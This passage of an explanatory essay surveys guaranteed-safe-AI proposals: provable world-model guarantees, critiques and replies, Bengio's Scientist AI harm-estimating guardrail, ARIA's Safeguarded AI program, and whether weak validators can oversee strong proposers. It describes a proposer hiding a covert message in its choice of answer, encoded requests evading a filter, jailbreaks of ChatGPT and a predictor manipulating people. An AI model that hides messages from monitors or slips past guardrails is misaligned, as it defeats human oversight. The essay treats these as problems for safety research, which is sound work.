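To support the second step, Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. As in the earlier designs, the guarantee places no conditions on the proposer, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

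They also give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If a world model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance that it makes no errors is 90.5 percent over a plan of 1,000 steps, but only 37 percent over one of 10,000 steps. This is a worst case, since many errors would do no harm. A more rigorous proof wouldn't raise either figure, because the uncertainty comes from the world model.

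### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough to prove that a system is safe. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that there is no proof that today's DNA synthesis machines can't make smallpox or that drones can't crash. He argues that we would already have several such proofs if they were remotely practical, because they would be so valuable.

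Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's article that proofs are rare because they take so much skilled labor, which AI will soon supply. He also argues that engineers don't have to verify existing machines, since they can design new ones to be easy to verify. For a DNA synthesis machine, for example, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine can't make anything else. The proof is much easier because it doesn't have to establish which sequences are dangerous, but the board still has to know which ones are safe.

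Nora Ammann, another co-author, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. She suggests establishing that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, rather than by simulating the whole body. Such a check would also block some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is beyond current capabilities.

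Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can inspect and challenge the assumptions. But the fact that other approaches share the problem doesn't show that this one can solve it.

Specifying harm may be harder still. One commenter on Dickson's article describes a program that sends ordinary requests over the internet. Engineers might well prove that the program has no security holes, but they would need a description of every database it might reach to prove that its requests will never trigger an unknown bug in other people's databases. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues more generally that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm is necessarily incomplete.

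Ammann replies that the specification doesn't need to define harm in general. It can list the conditions that a particular system must avoid, or require only that a backup controller could still recover the system, as in the Simplex designs described earlier. She thinks this would suit power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended. Narrowing the approach makes it more believable, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, objects to this move. He complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, and the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. A guarantee for a power grid controller does little to answer him, because it doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant.

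The objection that has weakened most is that proof takes too much work. Proving even simple properties of software used to require rare specialists, and the work grew quickly with the size of the program. Now that language models can write formal proofs of new research results, much of that work will probably become easy. Young's abstract reports a proof in progress that even simplified versions of one kind of verification are NP-complete, which suggests that no method will be fast in every case. But "yes" answers to such questions have short certificates, as described earlier, so a powerful proposer could do the hard part of finding them. Easier proofs won't correct a wrong specification, though. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 account of the research program she now directs, Ammann expects that people will have to rely more and more on the specifications and assumptions as proof becomes easier.

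### Bengio's guardrail

For many actions nobody can write a proof, but it may still be possible to estimate the risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having goals or taking actions. When another AI proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

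As a guardrail, the Scientist AI could also work with rules in ordinary language. If a rule has several plausible meanings, the AI would estimate the chance that the action violates at least one of them. For example, a company might forbid its agent to share customer data but not say whether averages count. The AI would treat publishing an average as risky, although the company might have allowed it.

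In June 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, published a mathematical safety case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). It addresses the worry that the predictor might learn to pursue goals, for instance by giving predictions that manipulate people. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training never rewards the predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. *Safety from Honesty* argues that, under stated conditions, training is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system.

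The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of a harmful event too much compared with withholding it (the paper uses log-odds). Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that multiplies the odds by 5 or more. An answer that raises the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 multiplies the odds by about 10, so the guardrail blocks it. An answer that raises the risk from 20 to 50 percent gets through, because it multiplies the odds by only 4, from 1:4 to 1:1. A designer therefore can't choose the threshold without knowing how risky it is to withhold the answer. The paper notes that cases where withholding is already risky need separate analysis, and that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default (the fallback).

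The guardrail still has the gaps described in the truck example. The designer has to specify the harmful event, so the guardrail may miss a harm the designer left out, and its estimates can be wrong for the same reasons as any other model's. Unlike a proof checker, it can also be wrong about a case even when its specification and data are right.

### Both programs in 2026

The main attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to demonstrate AI controlling physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

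ARIA has since changed the program because AI models improved faster than Dalrymple, then the program's director, had expected (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the program and moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped the planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

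Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because code is much easier to model exactly than a hospital or a road. Ammann also cites an earlier US project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the change of plan means that the program, which is due to end in late 2027, will provide less evidence on whether the approach can work in the physical world, where critics doubt it most.

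In September 2026, LawZero received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to pay for more researchers and its own computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero's safety case is a mathematical argument, so researchers still have to find out whether a predictor trained at full scale meets the argument's conditions and estimates harm accurately.

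### Can a weaker validator oversee a stronger proposer?

If a validator is sound, it doesn't matter how much more capable the proposer is. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one in a minute and will catch a wrong grid however skilled the solver was. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof. Omohundro's proposed gatekeeper relies on this and, like proof-carrying code, accepts a solution only if it comes with a valid proof.

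A strong proposer can still choose among valid answers. If there are 1,024 valid delivery schedules, its choice could carry a hidden ten-bit message to another program. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The proposer can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where a task has many good answers, the designer could instead limit how many the proposer may choose from.

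When a validator has to understand what it is judging, its ability relative to the proposer matters. Suppose a user hides a harmful request in a code that takes an hour to break. A powerful model breaks the code and follows the request, but a filter with one second to decide can't distinguish the code from random letters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems showing that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model, and applies them to Bengio's proposal. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio accepts that the guardrail has to be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. The 2025 paper questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail must be that capable, since the Scientist AI would have similar abilities and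 probably cost about as much to run.

A guardrail may be able to predict harm well without being good at the agent's job, just as a food safety inspector doesn't have to be able to run a restaurant. But this helps only if judging harm is easier than doing the work, which is uncertain for the most capable agents. Bengio's condition implies that the guardrail would have to improve whenever the agents did.

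Work on mathematical proofs in ordinary language suggests that a model judge can miss mistakes in fluent writing. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites research in which judges gave near-perfect scores to some demonstrably false derivations. In Koren's own trial, one model proposed results in economic theory and a model from another company tried to refute them, catching three false claims. The trial covered a single problem and the two models were probably of similar ability, so it supports using an independent critic but doesn't show that a weaker one would do as well.

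A designer can make a weaker validator more useful by giving it an easier question to answer, for example by requiring certificates or allowing only reversible actions. The validator can also reject whatever it doesn't understand. A filter that blocked every message it couldn't read would stop the coded request, along with every harmless message in code. This rule is safe as long as the validator can tell when it doesn't understand, but it may reject many of the proposals that made the stronger proposer worth using.
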